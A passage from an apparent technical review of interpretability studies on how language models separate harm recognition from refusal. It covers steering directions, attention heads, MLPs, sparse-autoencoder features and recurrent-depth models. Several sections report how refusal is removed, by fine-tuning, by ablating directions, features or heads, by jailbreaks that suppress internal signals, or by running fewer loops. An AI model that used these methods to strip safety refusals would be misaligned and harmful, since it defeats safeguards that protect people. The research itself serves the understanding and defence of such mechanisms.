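$$\bar{x}(1,0) - \bar{x}(0,0) = u, \qquad \bar{x}(0,1) - \bar{x}(0,0) = v.$$

The first comparison uses harmful requests that the model answers, and the second uses harmless requests that it refuses.

### Four groups of requests, two tokens

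Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds. Working with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they started from the observation that the models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the user's request were deleted, even though the request itself was intact. This suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens, at least in some cases, and that the last token of the request might encode something else.

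They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, harmless but refused. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference points. For each request in the other two groups, they measured which reference group its activations resembled more. Writing $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ for the average activations of the refused harmful requests and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ for those of the accepted harmless ones, the score is

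$$\Delta(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{AH}}).$$

If activations at a token reflect whether a request is harmful, harmful requests that the model accepted should score high and harmless requests that it refused should score low. If they reflect whether the model will refuse, the scores should be reversed. Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern at the last instruction token, where a harmful request grouped with other harmful requests even when the model answered it. They found the second at the last template token, where the same request grouped with harmless requests that the model answers. They also examined the other template tokens and a few tokens at the end of the instruction, but only the last instruction token showed the harm pattern in all three models when averaged over the middle layers.

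Zhao and colleagues raise an alternative explanation for the pattern at the last template token. A model may answer a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless. The activations at that token would then still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly, and would match the model's behaviour because the mistake caused it. The correct classification at the last instruction token is evidence against this explanation, but later computation could have overturned that classification, so grouping alone cannot rule the explanation out.

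### Is a cake harmful?

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried steering the models. They computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, they reported a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone don't rule out that the harm direction is a second refusal direction.

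The reply inversion test gets around this. With an ordinary request, recognising harm and producing refusal words push the reply the same way. The test changes the task so that they push in opposite ways:

1. The prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" It instructs the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.
2. Without steering, the model answers "No", because cakes are harmless.
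3. The researchers add the harm direction. If it makes the cake register as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", a word that usually opens a compliant reply.
4. They add the refusal direction instead. If it only promotes words with the sense of a refusal, the answer should stay "No".

Steps 3 and 4 generally gave different answers, as predicted. They would have given the same answer if the two directions carried the same quantity. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on harmful requests, with the harm direction reversed.

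| The user wants to make | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | added: Certainly | added: No |
| a bomb | Certainly | subtracted: No | added: No |

The "Certainly" for the cake is the most informative result, because a direction that only promoted refusals should have made that word less likely. The "No" in the last column of the same row is much weaker evidence, since the model had already answered "No" and a direction with no effect would leave the answer unchanged. The refusal direction did change the answer in the bomb row, which makes it less likely that the direction has no effect.

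When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary of the work online, a reader objected to how they described the result. Their figure for this test reported a "refusal rate" that was actually the rate of "No" answers, but a model that answers "No" has not refused to answer. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", then it had failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal at all.

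The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does: it makes the model produce tokens with the sense of a refusal, and context determines whether those tokens decline the request. They granted that this may be shallower than true refusal, and left open whether language models have a general concept of declining or only a habit of producing certain words. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, some replies would decline outright and others would amount to "No". The objection doesn't affect the evidence for the harm direction, which is the change to "Certainly", but it does weaken the case that the refusal direction represents a decision.

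### Harm, or the last punctuation mark?

Harm is hard to measure at the last instruction token because the reading there can depend on how the sentence ends. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction at this token in small models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm reading. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction in these models mostly detected how sentences end. After Chang and colleagues removed the differences between last tokens, the remaining readings still agreed fairly well between most models trained on the same data, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that the direction also carried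 other information, but it doesn't show that the information was about harm.

The same confound could produce the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found at the last instruction token when harmful and harmless prompts end differently. But a punctuation detector less easily explains what made a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm.

Better-matched prompts reduce the problem. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and sentence form, such as a plan for a hidden, large-scale indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They made 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and another 100 drawn from all the categories, and tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful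 prompt and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal therefore coincide again in their data, and their directions could contain some of both. They too rely on reply inversion to tell the two apart.

From each category's direction $v_c$ they subtracted whatever lay along the general harm direction $v_g$:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - \hat{v}_g\,(\hat{v}_g \cdot v_c).$$

Park and colleagues then added the remainder, which they call a category residual, to harmless instructions. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points, but when they added it to ordinary requests, the model refused only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by just 5.1 points and led to refusals of 7.1%. This should not happen if harm and refusal are one quantity in the network. The refusal figures amount to one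 request and about seven out of 100, so the contrast depends mainly on the first residual, which had a large effect on the harm answer and almost none on refusal. Such cases were also exceptions, since within each model the categories that raised harm answers most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

Other studies change one of the two signals and check whether the other changes too. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the harm reading hardly changed. This is good evidence that refusal can be removed without removing the harm reading, though it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models still use that reading. Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks lower the refusal signal, while the harm reading stays high for some of them. *HARC* (2026), which recovered both directions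 in five model families, reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harm direction, in both cases before the model has generated any text.

### Two tokens are not two depths

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position, not by layer. They reported both signals over a range of layers but did not measure which one appears in an earlier layer.

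The steering results suggest that the harm signal influences refusal but not the reverse. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request led to a refusal, whereas adding the refusal direction generally did not change the answer about the cake's harmfulness. Within a single pass through the network, a change can only affect later computation, so at least part of the refusal signal must arise after the harm signal. The gap could be one layer or twenty. The two signals could also develop side by side through most of the network, with the harm signal contributing a little to the refusal signal at each layer.

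### More than two variables

The algebra above allowed one vector for harm and one for refusal. Evidence from several groups suggests that both are too few.

Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an online report that follows the model Olmo 3 7B through its training, describes a similar pattern, in which directions for different kinds of harm occupied a shared space with some structure rather than converging on a single line.

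Besides harmful requests, models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance at a template token before the reply. Most pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to orthogonal, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. At the strength the researchers chose, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction they added. Rates that close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was also broadly the same across directions when steering was weaker. The exceptions were in the other models, where the direction from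 incomplete requests brought refusals to only 65% in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Qwen-7B.

The directions differed mostly in the style of reply they produced. Directions from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it is not, and those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core and that each kind adds its own features. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across three models, more than removing any one kind's direction did. A shared core would also help explain the finding in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) that refusal directions carry over between languages.

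Wollschläger and colleagues draw a less unified picture. Instead of comparing prompts, they searched for directions by optimisation, asking for vectors that control refusal and otherwise change little. They found whole regions of them, in the shape of a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are at right angles, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. Cones of up to five dimensions existed in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The mixtures controlled refusal less reliably as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

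Two directions can be orthogonal at one layer and still affect each other in later ones. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the activations' component along the other also shrank in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Park and colleagues found that adding a category residual usually increased the general harm reading in later layers, even though the residual was orthogonal to general harm where they added it. A low cosine at one layer, such as the 0.1 between harm and refusal in Llama 2, is therefore weak evidence that two signals stay separate.

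Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either of two directions must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that approximately met this standard and controlled refusal, though the ones found later had weaker effects. This result is hard to reconcile with a single shared core. The difference in method may explain some of the conflict, since optimisation can find any direction that controls refusal, including those along which ordinary prompts seldom move activations. The researchers showed that specially constructed text can move activations along one of their independent directions, but this isn't evidence that typical harmful requests do so.

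*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) offers another way to interpret the yoga reply. It compares two types of request that Gemma-2-9B refuses: harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) says. The directions separating each type from neutral questions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 at layer 20 of 42. Removing features tied to harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features tied to questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, while harmful requests were still refused 95% of the time. With only 10 to 20 prompts per type, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast is large.

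Khindkar and Povarova then added the harmful-minus-neutral direction to questions about the model, and the model still refused most of them. Words about danger and illegality, along with stock refusal phrases, rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model stopped introducing itself as an AI assistant and instead mentioned information "that could be used to harm others". Adding the direction had changed the reason the model gave for a refusal it would have made anyway. Gemma 7B's warning about yoga may likewise have been a way of phrasing a refusal rather than a judgement about yoga. Khindkar and Povarova computed their direction at the position just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouped by behaviour, so activations there seem to represent the kind of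 refusal as well as whether the model refuses.

The two-variable picture can absorb these results if each variable becomes a family. Harm becomes a set of readings $h_c$, one for each category $c$, with a large shared part. Refusal becomes a common signal plus features that set the wording. A rough version of the routing between them is

$$f = \sum_c w_c\,h_c + g,$$

where $w_c$ is the weight that a model gives to each category and $g$ stands for reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with harm. Real routing need not be linear, but the formula shows where models might differ. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the three models largely agreed on which category residuals made a harmless instruction seem harmful, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. They agreed less on which ones led to refusal, at 0.59 to 0.80. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals of all 11 in Gemma and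 Qwen but came only fifth in Llama, although it was among the two strongest in all three models when the question was whether the instruction could cause harm.

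## Which parts of the network turn recognition into refusal?

Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding an attention update and an MLP update, so some of these updates must turn a harm reading into a refusal signal. Researchers have given two main answers about which ones do. Weng and colleagues attribute this step to the MLPs in late layers. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes an attention head near the middle of the network that triggers the refusal and later heads that amplify it.

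### Two scores for every update

Weng and colleagues scored each update for recognition and for refusal. Their measure of recognition is the separability gain, the change in a linear probe's AUROC when a layer adds the update to the residual stream:

$$\delta^A_\ell = \mathrm{AUROC}[x'_\ell] - \mathrm{AUROC}[x_{\ell-1}], \qquad \delta^M_\ell = \mathrm{AUROC}[x_\ell] - \mathrm{AUROC}[x'_\ell].$$

The superscripts $A$ and $M$ stand for attention and MLP. Even an update that carries a lot of information about harm has a gain of zero if the residual stream already held it, so the researchers also trained probes on the updates alone.

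The refusal writing score builds on RES, the logit-lens measure that compares tokens typical of refusals with tokens typical of compliance. The refusal set has eight tokens, among them "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance set has eight others, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". An update's score is the change in RES that it causes:

$$\mathrm{RWS}^A_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x'_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad \mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x'_\ell).$$

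An MLP that made refusal words more likely by the same amount for every request would get a high score without reacting to harm. $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ corrects for this by subtracting the average score on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Summing $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over all layers gives the net refusal writing of a model's attention or of its MLPs.

The table shows one layer with invented values. Each token set has only one token in this example, so RES is the logit of "cannot" minus the logit of "Sure".

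| Residual stream | Probe AUROC | Harmful request ("cannot", "Sure", RES) | Harmless request ("cannot", "Sure", RES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0.80 | 1.8, 3.0, −1.2 | 0.9, 3.0, −2.1 |
| After attention | 0.92 | 2.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 1.0, 3.0, −2.0 |
| After the MLP | 0.92 | 5.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.5, 4.0, −1.5 |

In this layer, attention makes harm more readable and the MLP writes the refusal. Attention has a separability gain of 0.12, while the MLP has none. The MLP raises RES by 4.0 for the harmful request and 0.5 for the harmless one, a $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ of 3.5. Attention raises RES by 0.2 and 0.1, a $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ of only 0.1.

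### Eighteen models before and after post-training

Weng and colleagues found this division of labour in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and the chat model post-trained from it. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, each paired with a harmless request that closely matched its sentence structure. They trained the probes on 70 of these request pairs and tested them on the other 30. They measured chat models at the last token before the reply and base models at the last token of the input.

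Averaged over layers, attention updates carried a more readable harm signal than MLP updates in all 36 models. The gap narrowed with depth. Attention updates also made harm more separable in the residual stream, mostly in early layers, while MLP updates barely changed separability or slightly reduced it.

The order was reversed for refusal writing, with higher net writing for MLPs than for attention in all 18 chat models. The largest MLP contributions came near the end of the network. Attention updates largely cancelled out. For every unit they wrote towards refusal, they wrote 1.20 units against it, compared with 0.32 for MLPs.

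Post-training increased the net amount that MLPs wrote toward refusal in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, and the net amount that attention wrote in 12 of them. It did not systematically make harm easier to read from either MLP or attention updates. In the base models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing toward refusal, slightly less than the 25% that an even spread over the layers would give. The median rose to 64% in the chat models.

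The researchers also followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through a chain of thought. Harm stayed readable throughout, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning than at its start and end. MLP refusal writing was weak at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the token just before the visible answer. It still reached 13.94 at that token with reasoning switched off, so the jump does not depend on a preceding chain of thought.

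### Attention is the only way in

The finding about recognition depends a good deal on where it was measured. At the last template token, information about the request can arrive only through attention, so the MLPs there can rearrange it but cannot add to it. Weng and colleagues suggest that MLP updates may have a low gain because the information is already present in the MLPs' input.

An early advantage for attention would therefore appear at this token even if only the MLPs at the instruction tokens recognised harm and attention just copied the result. The experiment shows that attention delivers the harm signal to where the reply begins, but not that attention computes it. Base models have no chat template, but even in them, the last word or punctuation mark of a request holds little information about the rest until attention moves it there.

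Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information from token to token in a running memory. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested it on harmful and harmless prompts matched so closely in wording that a probe on surface features had an AUROC of only 0.54. Harm was readable with an AUROC of 0.95 from the step size, which sets how much each token writes into the memory, and with an AUROC of 0.79 from the part of the same mechanism that selects the input. The paper also reports that a refusal direction from a transformer still controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba after being rotated into its activation space. The role that seems special to attention may therefore be one that any mechanism for moving information between tokens can fill.

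### Does a score built on vocabulary favour late layers?

Like the logit lens, RES misses signals that the output matrix cannot yet decode, so it could make refusal appear to start late regardless of where it starts. If a late MLP converted such a signal into a form the output matrix can decode, RES would attribute the whole refusal to that MLP.

The low scores during reasoning have a similar weakness. The token sets contain words that typically open a reply, and a sentence in the middle of a chain of thought rarely starts with "Sorry" or "Sure". A model could already have reasoned its way to a refusal without raising the score.

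As controls, Weng and colleagues built 16 vocabularies from random tokens, half of them chosen so that their vectors in the output matrix had lengths similar to those of the original tokens. They divided the positive writing towards refusal words by the median for the controls, so a ratio of 1 means no preference for refusal words. Post-training raised the ratio from 1.10 to 4.20 for MLPs and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention, and it rose in every pair. Post-training evidently does more than make MLPs write more strongly in all directions. But these controls don't address the translation problem, because no reply was about to begin with the random tokens. A stricter control would use words for another choice the model faces, such as which language to reply in.

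The researchers also replaced the original tokens with three other sets, two of which they derived from each model's own refusals and answers. The four sets and three models gave 12 combinations. MLPs had higher net writing than attention in 11 of them, and the largest positive MLP contribution came from the last layer in 11. The result therefore does not depend on a particular choice of words, although all four sets rely on the same output matrix.

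A comparison on identical inputs is more informative, because in the main experiment only the chat models received a chat template. For six pairs of base and chat models, the researchers gave both versions the same plain text, ending in a cue for the assistant's response. Net MLP writing was again higher after post-training in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 25% to 23%, and the peak moved earlier, from 74% of the network's depth to 58%.

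This result helps answer the objection about vocabulary, since a score that always peaked late could not have peaked at 58%. It also weakens the headline finding, because the move from 23% to 64% seems to depend partly on the chat template, although post-training does reliably strengthen refusal writing.

### Swapping updates between requests

The scores measure what each update adds, but not whether refusal depends on it. To test this, Weng and colleagues copied updates between matched harmful and harmless requests, always at the last token before the reply. Swapping one attention update at a time generally moved the final refusal score in the expected direction, more visibly in middle and later layers. The MLP in the same layer responded little, so any conversion of the attention signal into refusal must be spread over later layers.

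They then tested whether the effect of attention passes through later MLPs. The experiment compares three runs on a harmless request:

1. The model runs normally and ends with refusal score $S_{\text{clean}}$.
2. The researchers replace the attention updates in a few selected layers with those from the matched harmful request, which gives $S_P$.
3. They make the same replacement but hold the MLP updates in some selected later layers at their values from the normal run, which gives $S_{P+D}$.

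The share of the effect that the MLPs transmit is then

$$\frac{S_P - S_{P+D}}{S_P - S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If swapping attention raises the score from 0 to 10 and holding the MLPs brings it back to 3, the share is 70%. The table gives the measured shares and the number of refusals among 100 harmless requests in the three runs. For comparison, the researchers also held the same number of randomly chosen later MLPs.

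| Model | Selected MLPs | Random later MLPs | Refusals in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 30% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 74% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | not tested | 29, 29, 31 |

In the first three models, swapping attention produced many new refusals, and holding the MLPs fixed removed most of them. These results are stronger evidence than the scores because they come from complete replies. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap caused no additional refusals, so there was no effect for the MLPs to transmit.

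Holding later updates of any kind might simply bring the run closer to normal. To test this, the researchers held either the MLP updates or the attention updates at the same later layers, using 50 new pairs of requests. The MLPs accounted for 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Attention accounted for −15.4%, −34.6% and 19.2%, where a negative number means that holding attention made the effect larger. MLPs therefore transmit more of the signal than attention does at these depths.

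The causal evidence suggests that attention passes the harm signal to MLPs in the middle of the network, which does not match the picture of early attention and late MLPs. The researchers chose the attention layers where harm was most readable and then the earliest sustained run of refusal-writing MLPs after them. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they selected attention in layers 18 to 21 and MLPs in layers 21 to 23. In Gemma-4-12B, which has 48, they selected attention in layers 25 to 28 and MLPs in layers 32 to 35. None of these MLPs is in the last quarter of the network. The random set for Qwen3-8B fell on layers 32, 33 and 35, where refusal-writing is strongest by the vocabulary score, but it transmitted less than half as much as the selected MLPs.

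### A trigger and its amplifiers

Frank looked for attention heads that turn recognition into refusal. He used 120 pairs of prompts, each matching a sensitive prompt with a control of the same structure. For Qwen3-8B, the sensitive prompts concerned Chinese politics, so a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 was paired with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. He also analysed Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B in depth, and he used harmful requests as well as political ones.

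He first ranked all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B by direct attribution, which measures how much more a head's output adds to the final logits of refusal words than to the logit of the first word of a normal answer. Heads in the last layers ranked highest. Then, in one head at a time, he weakened the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, and he kept the ten heads where this had the most effect. He ran an interchange test on these ten, swapping each head's activations between the two prompts of a pair.

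The test needs a measure of behaviour. Let $y$ be the short continuation that the model writes after the control prompt. For any prompt $p$, the average surprise of those same words is

$$\ell(p) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid p, y_{<j}).$$

The words fit the control prompt $c$ better than the sensitive prompt $s$, so there is a gap $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$. For a head $h$, Frank defines

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G},$$

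with each term averaged over all the pairs before the division. The arrow means that the head receives its activations from the other prompt. Necessity is thus the share of the gap that closes when the head behaves as it would on the control prompt. Sufficiency is the share that opens when the head behaves as it would on the sensitive prompt. Suppose $\ell(s)$ is 3.0 and $\ell(c)$ is 1.0. If one swap lowers the 3.0 to 2.9, necessity is 5%, and if the opposite swap raises the 1.0 to 1.04, sufficiency is 2%.

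Frank treated a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, which he calls a gate. A head with necessity but little sufficiency was a candidate amplifier, since it strengthens a signal it cannot start. Finally, he set the trigger's output to zero and checked whether later heads contributed less to refusal words.

| Model | Layer of the trigger head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
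|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 36 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 of 32 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the trigger head attended to the sensitive term in political prompts and to ordinary punctuation in the controls. The amplifier heads, strongest in layers 22 and 23, attended mostly to formatting tokens. This fits a sequence in which one head detects the topic and others strengthen the resulting signal. Knocking out the trigger weakened later heads by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

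Direct attribution alone would have missed the trigger head, which ranked 292nd on the 120 pairs and supplied less than 1% of the total. The toy network shows how an early component can contribute to refusal entirely through later ones. Attention in layer 2 adds nothing to the refusal value, so its direct attribution is zero, but without it layer 5 would have had no harm value to convert.

The effects in Qwen3-8B are nonetheless very small. Swapping the trigger's activations closed about one ninetieth of the gap. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of signs in the data matched the head's combined score, so the effect is unlikely to be noise, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two prompts. Frank also ran the interchange test on only ten heads, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142.

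It is also doubtful how much of the Qwen result concerns refusal. An automated count found refusals in only 9 of the 120 replies to sensitive prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. Two human raters counted 22 and 44. The model answered most prompts, sometimes evasively or with a slant, so the gap in surprise mainly reflects differences between answers.

In Frank's test of Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 33 complete replies to harmful requests in each condition. The model refused all 33 requests without intervention and 32 after Frank switched off the trigger head. Switching off five heads in the trigger's layer still left 30 refusals. Refusals fell sharply only when he intervened on heads in several layers, dropping to 8 when he targeted ten heads. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29. The trigger head therefore does not control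 refusal by itself, whatever its influence on later heads.

The trigger played a larger role in one experiment. Frank encoded 120 requests in a letter-substitution cipher, and Phi-4-mini refused none of them. When he inserted the trigger's activation from the plain version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals, though no human checked these labels. The same procedure restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even when he inserted activations from ten heads, but that model had refused few of the plain requests.

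The evidence for a location near the middle comes from the three models in the table. Frank screened nine more models and picked the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency in each. In seven of the nine, that head was in the last eighth of the network. He did not test whether later heads depended on these heads, so they could well be amplifiers. Which head is selected also depends on the search method. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, one screen selected a head in layer 77 and another selected a head in layer 26.

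### Features and neurons before the refusal

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that do many things at once. Sparse autoencoders allow a finer search because they break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any given input.

Some researchers have traced refusal in Gemma-2-2B back to features at layer 5 of 26. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its influence on the refusal direction $\hat r$ ten layers later is

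$$g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_5}\left(\hat r \cdot x_{15}\right).$$

The gradient indicates which small change at layer 5 would most increase the refusal signal at layer 15. For a harmless request to plan how to hug someone, one of the most influential features represented sexual content. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, a feature for infectious disease had the same effect, and the refusal mentioned a dangerous pathogen. These results fit the idea that features for particular kinds of harm feed a common refusal signal. But the researchers had written prompts that the model was already close to refusing, so a small change was enough to make it refuse.

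This kind of push can fail on ordinary requests. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes neurons in gpt-oss-20b, an open 24-layer model from OpenAI, that were necessary for refusal but not sufficient. These neurons responded only to harmful prompts, and removing them made refusals disappear. But when the researchers activated them on harmless prompts, even very strongly, the model answered as usual.

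A component that requires two signals at once would behave this way. Suppose a later MLP writes refusal only if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.5$, where each signal is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Removing $h_1$ from a harmful request or adding it to a harmless one gives a sum of 1, so the model answers in both cases. In this simple form, a very large $h_1$ would cross the threshold by itself, but a limit on each signal's contribution would prevent that. A detector can therefore be necessary for refusal while being only one of several inputs to the decision.

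It is difficult to show that a feature is necessary for refusal, because other features can take over when it is removed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into an answer. Many of the features it found were inactive on the prompts in question: 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Although removing an inactive feature should make no difference, leaving these in place and removing only the active ones reduced the number of prompts on which refusal broke down from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, out of 861.

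Prakash and colleagues conclude that some features stay dormant until earlier ones are removed, then activate and restore the refusal. This could explain why Phi-4-mini kept refusing without its trigger head, and why swapping a single head seldom changed a response in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. The features are also hard to interpret, because only a minority concerned harm or violence, while most had descriptions that mentioned programming or punctuation. Those descriptions may be poor, or the search may have picked up general sentence-building features that a refusal needs to take its usual form.

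### One pathway or different measurements?

The choice of measure can reverse the answer. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which components assemble the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. For each component $k$, they took the difference $r_k$ between its average output on harmful and on harmless requests, and measured how much of the refusal direction $r$ it supplied:

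$$\alpha_k = \frac{r_k \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

Attention updates made the largest individual contributions in all four models. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over many layers, and in Qwen3-4B two MLPs pushed against refusal. This is nearly the reverse of what Weng and colleagues found with their vocabulary score.

Much of the contradiction comes from what each measure leaves out. Siu and colleagues computed their direction from a layer near the middle of each network, so no later MLP could contribute to it. They also computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones just before the reply, where harm and refusal normally coincide. An attention update that only delivered the harm signal would therefore seem to write refusal. The vocabulary score has the opposite bias, since it can miss a refusal signal until the network has converted it into words.

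Two measures can give very different results for the final layer. COAI Research found that the final layer of gpt-oss-20b reverses much of the safety signal that earlier layers build up. By the vocabulary score, the final layer usually contributes the most to refusal. These results come from different models, but both could hold in a single network if its last layer removes the internal signal as it converts it into words.

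Attention heads also differ in how jailbreaks affect them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that successful jailbreaks suppress one group of safety-relevant heads, mostly in early layers, while another group in middle layers stays active.

For Qwen3-8B, the accounts agree fairly well on depth. Frank found that a detection signal formed at layers 15 and 16, with the trigger head at layer 17 and the strongest amplifiers at layers 22 and 23. Weng and colleagues selected attention in layers 18 to 21 and MLPs in layers 21 to 23. When Frank applied the logit lens to his political prompts, refusal words first appeared at layer 24 and became most common at layers 34 and 35. The late MLPs that dominate the vocabulary score may therefore mostly affect the wording of a refusal that the middle layers have already initiated.

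Neither account rules out a role for the other's components. Frank attributes about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B to MLPs, and about 61% when the prompts all concern one topic. By a separate measure, swapping a whole MLP update had a larger effect than swapping the trigger head, although the trigger head is only one of 32 heads in its layer.

The accounts conflict over what attention does after the handover. Frank describes heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-8B as amplifiers. Weng and colleagues held all the attention updates in layers 20 to 23 of the same model at their normal values. This should have weakened the transmitted refusal signal if those layers amplified it overall, but the signal became a third stronger. Other heads in the same layers may oppose refusal and outweigh the amplifiers. Frank found one in layer 22 that contributed more to refusal words after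 he knocked out the trigger. The prompts could also explain the difference. Frank identified the amplifiers using questions about Chinese politics, most of which the model answered, while Weng and colleagues used harmful requests.

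## How late is the decision taken?

The components that turn detected harm into a refusal signal seem to start working near the middle of the network, but later layers could still reverse the response. To find out when the response is settled, researchers change the later computation and check whether the model still refuses. A response may withstand one change but not another, so experiments that make different changes may point to different layers.

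### Running the same layers fewer times

Most transformers run each layer once. A recurrent-depth model runs one block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_k$ is the model's state after $k$ loops, and $f$ is the block, which uses the same weights in every loop. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measures what such models lose when they stop early. It covers four Ouro models, which loop their whole stack of layers and were trained with four loops, and Huginn-0125, which loops only a middle block and was trained with an average of 32.

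Their main measure is the refusal gap:

$$D = \Pr(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - \Pr(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

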